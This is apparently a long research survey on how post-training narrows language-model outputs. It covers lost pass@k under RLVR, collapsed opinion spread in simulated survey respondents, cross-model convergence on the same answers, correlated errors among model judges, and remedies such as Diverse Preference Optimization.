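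The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over about 7,500 problems. The share of problems that the model answered correctly at least seven times out of eight rose from 16% to 64%. Between passes 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Wu and colleagues saw a similar trend when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DAPO. On a set of olympiad problems, the number of questions the model could no longer solve grew from 22 at step 30 to 61 at step 300, while the number it could newly solve fell from 13 to 5.

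To test the explanation, the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight answers were wrong. Ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from these problems, but the researchers' reward of −1 for wrong answers makes those answers less likely and shifts probability to others. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on both harder benchmarks. Training only on problems with more correct answers tended to produce larger declines.

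This is good evidence that the choice of training problems matters, but weaker evidence that the model learned to solve new ones. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will almost certainly solve it within 256 attempts, but it will fail eight attempts in a row 66% of the time. The model could therefore already solve many of the "unsolved" problems if given more attempts. The team also found problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts but that became solvable during ordinary RLVR. One later success is weak evidence of learning, because an unchanged model would be equally likely to get that success in either test. At least five later successes are needed for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. All the results come from single training runs.

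The account also doesn't explain why pass@256 would fall. Training on a problem the model already solves can't raise pass@256 on that problem much, but it shouldn't lower it either, as long as the model keeps solving it. The drop must therefore occur on other problems. Training probably makes the model drop a method that it doesn't need for the training problem but that is its only way to solve a different one.

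### Lost problems and lost methods

Pass@k can fall because a model can no longer solve a problem or only because it solves the problem less often. A model can also lose a method of solving a problem without any fall in pass@k. The invented numbers below show why studies of the same model could reach different conclusions.

| Change on one problem | Success rate, before → after | pass@256, before → after | pass@8,192, before → after |
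|---|---|---|---|
| Solved less often | 1% → 0.1% | 92% → 23% | 100% → 100% |
| Almost never solved | 1% → 0.001% | 92% → 0.3% | 100% → 8% |
| One of two methods lost | 30% → 90% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

A study that stops at 256 attempts would probably record a loss in both of the first two cases, whereas 8,192 attempts would usually distinguish them. Yue and colleagues used between 128 and 1,024 attempts in most tests, so some of the problems they count as lost may only have become rarer successes. Most users won't sample thousands of answers, so a model that solves a problem 90% of the time is much more useful to them than one that solves it 1% of the time. The losses matter more to someone who wants to train the model further, since reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to learn from.

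Lochab and colleagues point out that the RLVR reward doesn't discourage a model from losing one method while another still works. Zhou and Li found that the range of solutions halved even on number puzzles that their model could still solve. Their result is compatible with a stable pass@k, and so is Wen and colleagues' finding that more of a trained model's reasoning is correct.

### Whether larger models lose less

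Wu and colleagues found that models with 1.5 billion parameters lost 6–7% of the problems they had solved before RLVR, while 14-billion-parameter models lost about 1%. Larger models may lose less, but these models also had different developers and training recipes. The tests of the 14-billion-parameter models used half as many attempts and left out LiveCodeBench. Before RLVR, those models also failed only 107 and 128 of 1,547 mathematics questions, so RLVR could add few new successes in mathematics.

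Yue and colleagues and Wen and colleagues both observed the crossover at large k in models with 32 billion parameters, so size alone does not remove it. The 2026 overtraining experiments used only a 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-5.6 Sol's repetitive but correct graph colourings can't show whether RLVR made any problems unsolvable for frontier models. Testing this would require the same model from before RLVR and problems hard enough for the model to fail.

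## Contested questions and the majority answer

When a model always gives the same answer to a question that divides people, such as one about divorce or immigration, that answer may be the majority's or one that few people share. This depends on the comparison group, which could be the raters whose preferences shaped the model's training, a national population or other language models.

In the best-known early comparison of models with the American public, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) found that models trained with human feedback leaned left of American demographic groups and poorly reflected the views of some of them, such as people aged 65 and over (summarised in Ziaei, 2026, *The Limits of Simulated Societies*). That doesn't look like a drift towards the national majority. Durmus and colleagues then compared models with people in many countries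 and found that the models' answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries.

### Survey answers at each stage of training

Ziaei used the World Values Survey, in which people around the world answer the same questions. Each prompt used about 60 words to describe one real respondent from one of 12 countries, including their age, religion, trust in others and general values, and the model had to answer as that person. The test covered six questions and 10,000 answers.

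The main measure divides the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the real ones, for each country and question, and averages the results. A score of 1 means the simulated people vary as much as the real ones. The measure differs from output diversity because each simulated person answers only once. The table shows results for Tülu 3, starting with its base model, Llama 3.1 70B.

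| Stage | Exact answers predicted | Spread, all countries | Spread, 5 Western countries | Spread, 7 other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After SFT | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After DPO | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After RLVR | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| DPO version, further trained on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

SFT halved the spread and barely improved accuracy. It also opened a gap between Western and other countries that the base model did not have. RLVR changed the spread by less than the margin of error. Few studies have checked whether rewards for correct answers narrow a model's opinions, and in this one they had very little effect. But Tülu 3's RLVR stage covered mathematics and checkable instructions, and the survey prompt asked for a single number with no written reasoning, so a model trained to reason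 at length could behave differently.

The base model's extra variety was partly noise. Its answers varied more than people's, and its average error was larger than Tülu 3's at any stage. Its overall mix of answers was still closer to the human mix than any other model's in the study, though the margins of error overlap.

Accuracy alone is weak evidence that a model can tell people apart. Always giving the most common answer to each question would have been right 52.6% of the time, and GPT-4o, the best of the eleven models without survey training, scored 52.8%. Always giving each country's most common answer would have scored 63.2%, even though everyone in a country would get the same answer to a given question.

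### Training on people's answers

The last row of the table shows a model whose answers moved towards national majorities. Ziaei took the DPO version of Tülu 3 and trained it with DPO again, on answers to 15 other survey questions, to favour each respondent's own answer over someone else's. Accuracy rose by 8 points and the spread fell. Raising the temperature to 1 after this training changed only 3.7% of the answers.

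Training a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, on the survey answers raised its accuracy by about 14.5 points with either SFT or DPO, but SFT reduced the spread by 0.05 and DPO by 0.11. This fits the theory that DPO sharpens majorities.

A reward meant to reflect public opinion can eliminate minority views, as a reinforcement learning run on the same model shows. The reward for each answer was the share of people in that country who gave it, divided by the share who gave the most common answer. If people split 60–40, the majority answer gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0.67. A model that copied this split would average 0.87, so it does better by always giving the majority answer. The spread of answers fell from 0.73 to 0.21.

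When a model gives its single best guess, some loss of spread is reasonable, because people who fit the same description often disagree and best guesses vary less than their real answers. Ziaei estimates that perfect guesses based only on these descriptions would keep about 31% of the human spread. After survey training, Tülu 3 kept well over that in Western countries but only 11% in Nigeria, 16% in Ethiopia and 25% in Kenya. In those three countries, its answers missed differences that could have been predicted from the descriptions.

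### A shared answer that few people give

The answer a model gives uniformly can also be one that only a minority of people hold. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answer 27 survey items as each of 2,012 Singaporeans. The prompts described each person by 14 characteristics, such as age, religion and job. The study compared a "fast" method, which puts the whole questionnaire in one prompt, with a "slow" one, which asks a few questions at a time.

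The simulated answers kept 23% of the human standard deviation with the fast method and 24% with the slow one, or about a sixteenth of the variance. On eight items, every simulated person gave the same answer under both methods. The table gives average answers for five of the 27 items.

| Item | Scale | People | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration gives people from poor countries a better living | 0 (disagree) to 2 (agree) | 1.48 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
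| Immigration gives asylum to political refugees | 0 to 2 | 0.52 | 1.76 | 1.30 |
| Divorce | 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always) | 4.14 | 6.02 | 6.24 |
| Homosexuality | 1 to 10 | 3.38 | 5.05 | 4.20 |
| Theft | 1 to 10 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The averages and standard deviations imply that about two-thirds of Singaporeans and all the simulated people agreed with the first statement. About 70% of Singaporeans disagreed with the second statement, but the simulated people leaned towards agreement. The simulated people were also more accepting of divorce and homosexuality than the real respondents.

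On the morality of homosexuality, the model's answers kept 66% to 70% of the spread in human answers, the most of any item. Lam and colleagues tested only one finished model, so their results don't show which part of its training reduced the spread.

### Personas that answer alike

More detailed descriptions might bring back individual differences. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 invented personas, each with 26 attributes such as nationality, politics and hobbies. The models answered a 44-item personality questionnaire and 131 moral scenarios, all on five-point scales.

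On the personality items, 2,058 Americans used an effective 3.69 of the five options on average. Seven of the eight models used fewer, between 1.36 and 3.58. The eighth used more, but its combinations of answers rarely resembled any real person's. The comparison is imperfect because the personas came from many countries and included unusual combinations of attributes.

The models also exaggerated the traits that the prompts named. Qwen3-32B's personas with high and low levels of a trait differed by 13.7 standard deviations, whereas human groups usually differ by less than 0.5. So a simulated population can contain sharply different types while the members of each type are nearly identical.

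A persona's ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's answers to the moral scenarios. Qwen3-4B gave the same rating for every persona on 17 of the 131 scenarios. Xiao and colleagues had no human answers to these scenarios, so they can't tell whether the shared ratings were majority views.

Further training on role-play made two models less varied. Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the personality items covered an effective 3.36 options, but those of a version that its developers had fine-tuned on literary characters covered only 1.36, with the middle option chosen 84% of the time. A model that nearly always answers "neutral" has collapsed, but not toward anyone's opinion. All eight models had already been post-trained, so the study can't show whether their answers had become less varied since the base stage, as Olmo 3's did on questions about values.

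### Reasoning about what people disagree on

In the best test of how well reasoning models predict human disagreement, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models what share of annotators (the people who label data for machine learning) would call a post hateful, see a certain emotion in it, or prefer one chatbot answer to another. Their paper, *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compares DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models from the same series, which it groups as RLVR models, with ordinary instruction-tuned models built on the same base models.

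The reasoning models' estimates were closer to the true shares in 62% of comparisons on a random sample of items. On items where at least a third of the annotators dissented, the estimates were closer in only 18%. Overconfidence would produce this pattern, because a model that predicts near agreement is right about most items and badly wrong about disputed ones. The win rates don't show the direction of the errors, though.

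By contrast, when Ni and colleagues asked the ordinary models to think step by step, the models' estimates on disputed items improved in 70% of comparisons. So the problem seems to come from how developers trained the reasoning models, not from reasoning before an answer. Reinforcement learning itself may not be the cause, because DeepSeek made the smaller models by fine-tuning them on R1's output, and they could have picked up the narrowness of a single teacher model.

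How the model was asked mattered even more. In 98% of comparisons on disputed items, asking a model what share of annotators chose each label worked better than sampling ten answers and counting them, though sampling was usually better for predicting the majority label. A model can therefore report that people disagree and still give the majority's answer nearly every time it is sampled.

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, had five models judge 100 moral scenarios, such as trolley problems and pandemic triage, with reasoning switched on and off and each model's weights unchanged. Agreement between the models was 0.78 in instant mode and 0.79 in thinking mode, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance. Switching modes changed between 1% and 9% of a model's verdicts. The study had no human answers for comparison.

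On the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed in instant mode, agreement rose from 0.08 to 0.23. This could be chance, because the margin of error on the change includes zero, and a related test was no longer significant after Madur corrected for the number of tests. The choice of scenarios also favours a rise, because models that happened to disagree the first time will tend to agree more the second time. Overall agreement hardly changed, so new disagreements on the other 79 scenarios probably cancelled most of the gain.

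The amount of reasoning in thinking mode also varied widely, from an average of 33 tokens per answer for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. Gemini 3 Flash's "instant" setting still allowed a little reasoning.

Xiao and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Qwen3-32B's personas and found almost no difference between thinking on and thinking off. On the moral scenarios, the effective number of options the personas chose was 1.83 with thinking on and 2.01 with it off. Neither on–off comparison can show the effect of training for reasoning, because both modes use the same weights.

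### Training a model towards one side

Unlike these studies, *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) changes the views in the training data and measures the result. It uses 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite ends of a cultural value, such as planning every day of a trip or leaving it flexible. The questions cover six such values, including individualism versus loyalty to one's group and deference to authority versus an equal voice.

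For each value, the team trained one copy of a model towards one end and another copy towards the opposite end. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They increased the training pressure by training for longer or, with DPO and RLHF, by weakening the KL penalty. Some RLHF runs also used preference data in which 25% or 45% of the questions favoured the opposite end. The test questions were new, and more than half were about work and family, topics left out of the training.

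The trained side became the default under all three methods. With SFT, models chose it on nearly all the new questions early in the first pass through the data, even when they had originally leaned the other way. The effect was about as strong for work and family as for topics in the training data. It also appeared when the models answered in their own words, although they had been trained only on multiple-choice questions.

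The models also lost steerability. The team described one side in the prompt and told the model to answer accordingly, even if it would otherwise recommend something else. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed this instruction for both sides. The original models nearly always did. As the pressure increased, the models followed the instruction less often, and when they failed, they chose the trained side regardless of the prompt. Steerability lasted longer in free-form answers. Some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words, though this ability also declined with more training.

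The training signal was deliberately one-sided, so the results show what consistent training in one direction can do, not how far ordinary post-training goes. Commercial developers train on many goals at once, and few of their examples concern cultural values. There is some evidence from ordinary models, however. Dierking and colleagues report that Sorensen and colleagues found released instruction-tuned models less steerable than their base models across a broad set of tasks.

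The measurements also have weaknesses. GPT-4 wrote the questions, though researchers reviewed them. The team ran each configuration only once. The multiple-choice tests compare only the probabilities of the letters A and B. In most of the RLHF setups, these together made up less than 40% of the total probability after training, so the comparison leaves out most of what the model might have written.

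### Whether the model can't or won't

A model might fail to follow the instruction because it can't identify which answer fits the requested view, or because it can but doesn't give that answer. To distinguish these cases, Dierking and colleagues added a recognition test. They described one side in the prompt and asked the model which of the two answers expressed that side, without asking it to adopt the view. Again, the model had to be right for both sides.

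Recognition fell at nearly the same rate as steerability, and steering rarely worked on questions where recognition failed. On fewer questions, the model recognised the right answer but didn't give it. After the Llama models' one-sided SFT, the team trained them briefly on recognition questions covering both sides.

| Test on new questions | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|
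| Default: which side the model chooses unprompted | Trained side, nearly always | Trained side, mostly |
| Steerability: following both sides on request | Near 0% | Over 90% |
| Recognition: identifying both sides | Near 0% | Over 90% |

This result shows that a model can keep a strong default and still adopt other views on request. It is weaker evidence that steering fails because recognition fails, which the team does not claim to have proved. The two kinds of prompt have similar wording, so practice on one may directly improve the other.

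A low recognition score also doesn't prove that the model has lost the ability to recognise the other side's answer. A model that has learned to always pick the individualist option will pick it in the recognition test too, and so get one of the two descriptions wrong even if it can tell the answers apart. The quick recovery suggests that much of the knowledge was still there, as do the models that could argue for a view they no longer selected. A trained habit of choosing one side would explain these results at least as well as a lost ability.

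### When one answer is right

Whether a model should always give the same answer can depend on whether it is advising people or simulating them. For example, if many people believe a misconception, an assistant should still give the correct answer, but a simulation of those people should include the misconception.

The same applies to grave wrongs. One of Ziaei's six questions is whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, rated from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The version of Tülu 3 trained on survey answers produced 1 for all 1,544 simulated respondents, and GPT-4o's answers did not vary either. As advice, 1 is the right answer, and it is also the majority answer, given by about 79% of the real respondents. But real respondents averaged 2.2 in Nigeria and 3.4 in Kenya. A charity that used the simulation to plan a campaign against domestic violence would wrongly conclude that nobody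 thinks a man is ever justified in beating his wife.

Uniform output does little harm when nearly everyone agrees. On a question about the importance of family, every model lost most of the variation found in human answers but still matched the answer of almost 90% of respondents.

Where reasonable people disagree, a single default answer can still be useful if the user can override it. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests a recipe with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. Loss of steerability is a more serious problem than having a single default, because it leaves the assistant useful only to people who already share that default.

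Models can also hide disagreement when they label data, and this is harder to notice. Ni and colleagues point out that developers increasingly use models in place of human annotators, and that a good system would flag disputed cases for a person to review. If a model predicts near agreement on a post that would have divided human annotators, it won't flag the post, and the majority label will go into the data with no sign that people would disagree.

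## Whether different models give the same answers

If one model always gives the same answer, a user can try another, but several studies have found that different models often respond similarly to open-ended requests and make similar mistakes. It is hard to say how much of this agreement is surprising, because good answers to the same question usually have a lot in common.

### The Artificial Hivemind

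For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended queries that people had sent to GPT-4. They sampled 50 answers per model to each of 100 queries, using more than 70 models, and reported 25 of the models in detail. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to a query had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models to the same query had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Answers to unrelated queries scored 0.1 to 0.2.

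Some answers overlapped word for word. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "sleek, without compromising". Two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a self-help page, though this is less surprising because they come from the same developer. For each query, the team also selected the 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers from the 25 models. These came from about eight models on average, whereas all 50 would come from a single model if every model answered in its own distinct way.

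Jiang and colleagues also tested how well automatic scores match human ratings when people disagree about an answer. They collected 25 human judgments on each of 750 answers and 500 pairs of answers, and compared them with scores from six reward models, four language models acting as judges, and the probabilities that 56 language models assigned to the answers. All three kinds of score matched the average human rating less well when the answers were of similar quality or when the raters disagreed. This could affect diversity, because preference training magnifies any difference between the scores a reward model gives to two equally good answers.

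However, the test itself partly causes the drop. Average ratings hardly differ among answers of similar quality, and much of the remaining difference depends on which 25 people did the rating, so any scorer would match these averages less well. Parikh says the result shows that judges and reward models prefer the most common answers, but this comparison doesn't measure that preference.

### How much similarity to expect

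In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined the study and concluded that it doesn't establish its main claim, though they don't argue that models are diverse.

The best-known example from Jiang and colleagues' study is a request for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot of the answers' embeddings, they saw two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues first repeated this test with 15 mostly newer models and 12 topics. Two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in the embeddings. Three clustering methods found between 4 and 52 groups per topic, which rules out two groups but also shows how much the count depends on the method.

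They then had Claude Fable 5 read the answers and record what each one compared time to. River appeared in 80.5% of them and weaver in 13.6%. In answers from 43 of the original study's models, river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. The two-group description was therefore wrong, but the models look more alike on this prompt than that description suggested, because one idea dominates. The prompt also favours the hivemind claim, since time was among the least varied of the 12 topics.

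The comparison with unrelated queries is a bigger problem, because answers to the same prompt share a subject and will always look more similar than a pair in which one answer introduces a fictional religion and the other discusses oxygen. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity between answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. They identified these pairs by having a language model label each answer's main idea and, separately, by clustering the embeddings.

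| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (by label) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (by clustering) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same prompt and same model, any ideas | not given | 61% |

A score above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers share an idea. The last row comes from Jiang and colleagues, who used a sampling setting meant to increase variety. Its value is still two to three times as high as those in the rows for different ideas, so a real effect remains.

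But that row compares answers from one model, so the remaining evidence is mainly that models repeat themselves. The averages for answers from different models range from 0.71 to 0.82, and the low end is about the same as for pairs with different ideas. The metaphor labels are better evidence of agreement between models, though they cover only one prompt. The count of eight models is also hard to interpret because it lies between the 1 expected if the models were completely distinct and the 22 expected if they all answered alike.

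Neither team has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human writers might do so nearly as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them. In a version of their paper available in October 2026, Jiang and colleagues call the two groups "visual" and use the comparison with unrelated queries only as a guide to the scale.

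### One-word answers

Parikh avoids the threshold problem by asking for one word, so two answers either match or don't. To score how unusual an answer is, he compares it with the answers of all the other models:

surprisal = −log₂[(c + 1) / (N + V)]

Here c is the number of times the other models gave that answer, N is the total number of answers they gave, and V is the number of distinct answers. If the other models gave 832 answers to "Name a tree", naming 10 different trees and answering oak 790 times, oak scores 0.09 bits. A tree that no other model named scores about 9.7 bits. A model's overall score is its average over all 96 categories, and each extra bit means its answers are half as likely among the other models.

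Scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4. The most conventional models were mainly large developers' heavily post-trained assistants, and the most unusual were lightly post-trained models and models tuned for role-play.

In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of all the models' answers. Sahara was 99% of the deserts and hammer was 95% of the tools. When the prompt was just "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity". When models didn't give the most common answer, they usually gave the second most common one. Mustard was 91% of the condiments other than ketchup, and broccoli was 83% of the vegetables other than carrot.

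Oak was just as dominant when models could answer at any length, so the one-word limit doesn't explain the agreement. The 87 models from major developers agreed slightly more than the full set, so small models don't explain it either.

Parikh could compare the models' answers with the first answers of American students in 20 categories. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of them, and their most common answer averaged 69% of responses, compared with 36% for the students. The clearest exception was countries, where 66% of the students named the United States, while the models named it twice in 820 answers. That probably reflects where the students lived more than any breadth in the models. The models also rarely gave some common human answers. For example, 14% of the students named orange as their first fruit, but it appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers.

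### Whether models repeat the most common word

Parikh found that models tended to give common words more often than rare ones, but the link was weak. The study used a general word-frequency list as a simple test of whether models repeat whatever is most common in their training text. The models' top answer was also the most common word on that list, among all the answers they gave, in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet it made up only 4 of the 828 vegetables they named. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked. Choosing words in proportion to their frequency would produce the models' top answer 12% of the time on average, but the models gave it 63% of the time.

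This rules out the idea that models pick the most frequent word that fits, but they may still pick the word that most often answers such a question. For example, "potato" may be more common overall because it appears in recipes, while "carrot" may be more common as an example of a vegetable. Testing this would require searching the training text for such examples, because a word-frequency list doesn't show how each word is used.

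Carrot made up 92% of the models' answers. A carrot majority in the training text would explain why carrot was the most common answer, but would not by itself explain so large a share, because a model that reproduced the text's proportions would name other vegetables as often as the text does. Either carrot would have to be equally dominant in the text, or a later stage of training would have to increase its lead.

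### Newer releases

Newer models are not consistently more conventional. Across 58 models from six developers, newer models tended to have slightly lower surprisal (correlation −0.27). When Parikh compared models only with others of similar size, the correlation weakened to −0.12, which could be due to chance.

Changes over time also differ by developer. Scores fell from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 2.11 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1.13 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Grok and Qwen also became more conventional. Claude's score fell from 2.29 to 1.00 with Opus 4.5. It is back up to 1.98 with Sonnet 5.5, but Opus 5.5 is still close to the minimum at 1.35.

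DeepSeek's scores show that training after the base model can make answers less conventional. An early 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 scored 1.61 and V3.2 scored 3.23, and Parikh reports that V3.2 came from further training of the same base. Much of the difference came from variation among sampled answers, since the scores at temperature 0 were 1.48 and 2.03.

### Where the agreement comes from

To find out when in training models start to agree, Parikh gave the same prompts to models whose developers had released a version from each stage. The table shows how often each version gave the most common answer among the 105 models.

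| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

SFT made the largest difference in all three. Some of this change is just the model learning to answer questions, so Parikh also compared the probabilities each base model gave to about six leading answers per category. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In Olmo 3.1 32B, SFT left that figure at 68% but raised the top answer's share of these answers' combined probability from 44% to 58%.

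*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) argues for the same account. It argues that SFT reveals and amplifies the base model's existing preferences and doesn't introduce new ones. The researchers fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors on unrelated topics, then asked it for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. For four of the five topics, the model clearly preferred one comparison, although none of these comparisons appeared in the fine-tuning data.

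Next they added a single example for each topic. When the example used the comparison the model already preferred, that comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of answers. When it used the model's sixth choice, that choice made up 1% to 12% of answers. Odd comparisons, such as "time is a sandwich", had no effect, and river was still the most common comparison for time. But when the researchers repeated an odd metaphor about time five to seven times among about a thousand training examples, the model learned it, so SFT can introduce a new preference.

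"Serendipity" may be another case. The Olmo 3.1 32B base model never picked the word in 199 attempts, but after SFT it was the most common answer, at 14%. DPO and RLVR then reduced its share to 2%.

Fortier and colleagues also prompted three base models directly. Plain completion gave varied metaphors, but opening the prompt with "Sure! Happy to help" produced strong preferences. Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge, but each had a different favourite for nostalgia. So base models agree on some topics, but not all, before post-training. Post-training also sometimes changed a model's favourite metaphor.

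These results don't show that ordinary human text created the preferences. Recent pretraining data can include text from earlier chatbots, and a prompt that sounds like an assistant may lead a base model to imitate them. Fortier and colleagues did not examine the pretraining data in detail, though a preliminary check suggested that frequency alone doesn't predict which comparisons models favor.

### Shared mistakes

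On questions with a right answer, accurate models agree mostly because they are right, so researchers measure agreement beyond what accuracy explains. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models would give the same answer if they erred independently and their wrong answers were spread evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are 90% accurate on four-option questions, expected agreement is 0.9² + 0.1²/3, or about 0.81. If they actually agree on 90% of questions, CAPA is 0.46. The full version of CAPA uses the probabilities each model gives to the options.

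Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when the comparison included only models from different developers. The trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in three datasets. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

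Differences in question difficulty can by themselves make models agree more often than their overall accuracy would suggest. Suppose half the questions are easy, and two models each independently get 90% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones right. Both are 50% accurate overall, so based on accuracy alone they would be expected to be both right or both wrong on half the questions. In fact, this happens on 82% of them.

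In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the same kind of data by estimating the difficulty of every answer option, which also captures how tempting each wrong option is. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a mistake that every model shares looks like a hard question. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed unrelated, and the agreement reappeared as they added models from other developers. The method can therefore hide real similarity, and they conclude that these data can't settle the question.

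Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models as judges picking the better of two responses. The last column below estimates how many independent judges would give as much information as the models tested together. It is calculated as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors.

| Judges | Accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
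|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Adjusting for difficulty as measured by the open models hardly changed the correlation among the frontier models. Training three small models with GRPO slightly lowered the correlation between their errors, so that kind of training doesn't explain the pattern.

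Mistakes in the answer key might explain some of the correlation between judges' errors. If 5% of the reference answers were wrong and each judge independently made real errors 3% of the time, the judges would appear 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.59. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors made little difference, but they report this for the weaker open models, whose many real errors would hide the effect. Wrong labels could also contribute to the trends that Goel and colleagues and Kim and colleagues found, because wrong labels account for a larger share of the apparent mistakes when a model is more accurate.

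Models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people.

Some correlation between errors is unavoidable, because two forecasters who both correctly give an event a 30% chance will be wrong by the same amount when it happens.

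Shared mistakes limit what a user gains by asking several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Choosing models with less similar errors doesn't necessarily make their majority vote more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined the five open judges with six frontier ones, the 11 judges were equivalent to 3.8 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

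## Ways to preserve or recover diversity

Developers can preserve diversity by changing what training rewards, and users can recover some of it by changing their prompts. These remedies also test explanations for the loss of diversity, because if removing a suspected cause restores it, that cause probably mattered. Gains reported in different papers can't be ranked, since the models, tasks and measures differ. Comparing remedies requires results for the same model on the same task.

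### Preferring rare answers of good quality

For DPO, developers often sample several answers to a prompt and train the model to prefer the highest-scoring one to the lowest-scoring one. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, changed only how the software picks this pair. Their method, DivPO, puts answers near the top of the reward range in one pool and answers near the bottom in another. The preferred answer is the rarest one in the top pool, and the rejected answer is the most common one in the bottom pool. The loss is the same as in DPO:

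L = −ln σ(β ln[π(y_c)/π_ref(y_c)] − β ln[π(y_r)/π_ref(y_r)])

Here y_c is the preferred answer, y_r is the rejected one, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The parameter ρ sets the width of each pool as a percentage of the reward range. At ρ = 0, DivPO is ordinary DPO. DivPO can measure rarity using the model's own probabilities, word counts or another language model as a judge.

The team trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to invent a person and give their first name, city of birth and job in JSON, a format for structured data. The reward only checked whether the JSON was valid, so both pools contained all the valid answers. The table shows the number of different names, cities and jobs in 10,000 outputs, as a percentage of the valid outputs. Both trained models learned from fresh samples throughout training.

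| Model | Names | Cities | Jobs | Valid JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 30.5 | 13.8 | 27.9 | 45.5 |
| After DPO | 11.6 | 3.2 | 10.8 | 100.0 |
| After DivPO (word counts) | 52.0 | 45.4 | 65.0 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 2.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 100.0 |

The paper's abstract describes this as 45.6% more diversity, but 45.6 is the gap in percentage points between the DPO and DivPO averages. DivPO's average is more than six times DPO's. A separate reward model gave the two methods similar scores. However, DivPO trained directly on the quantity the test measures, and the test would count a misspelt name as a new one.

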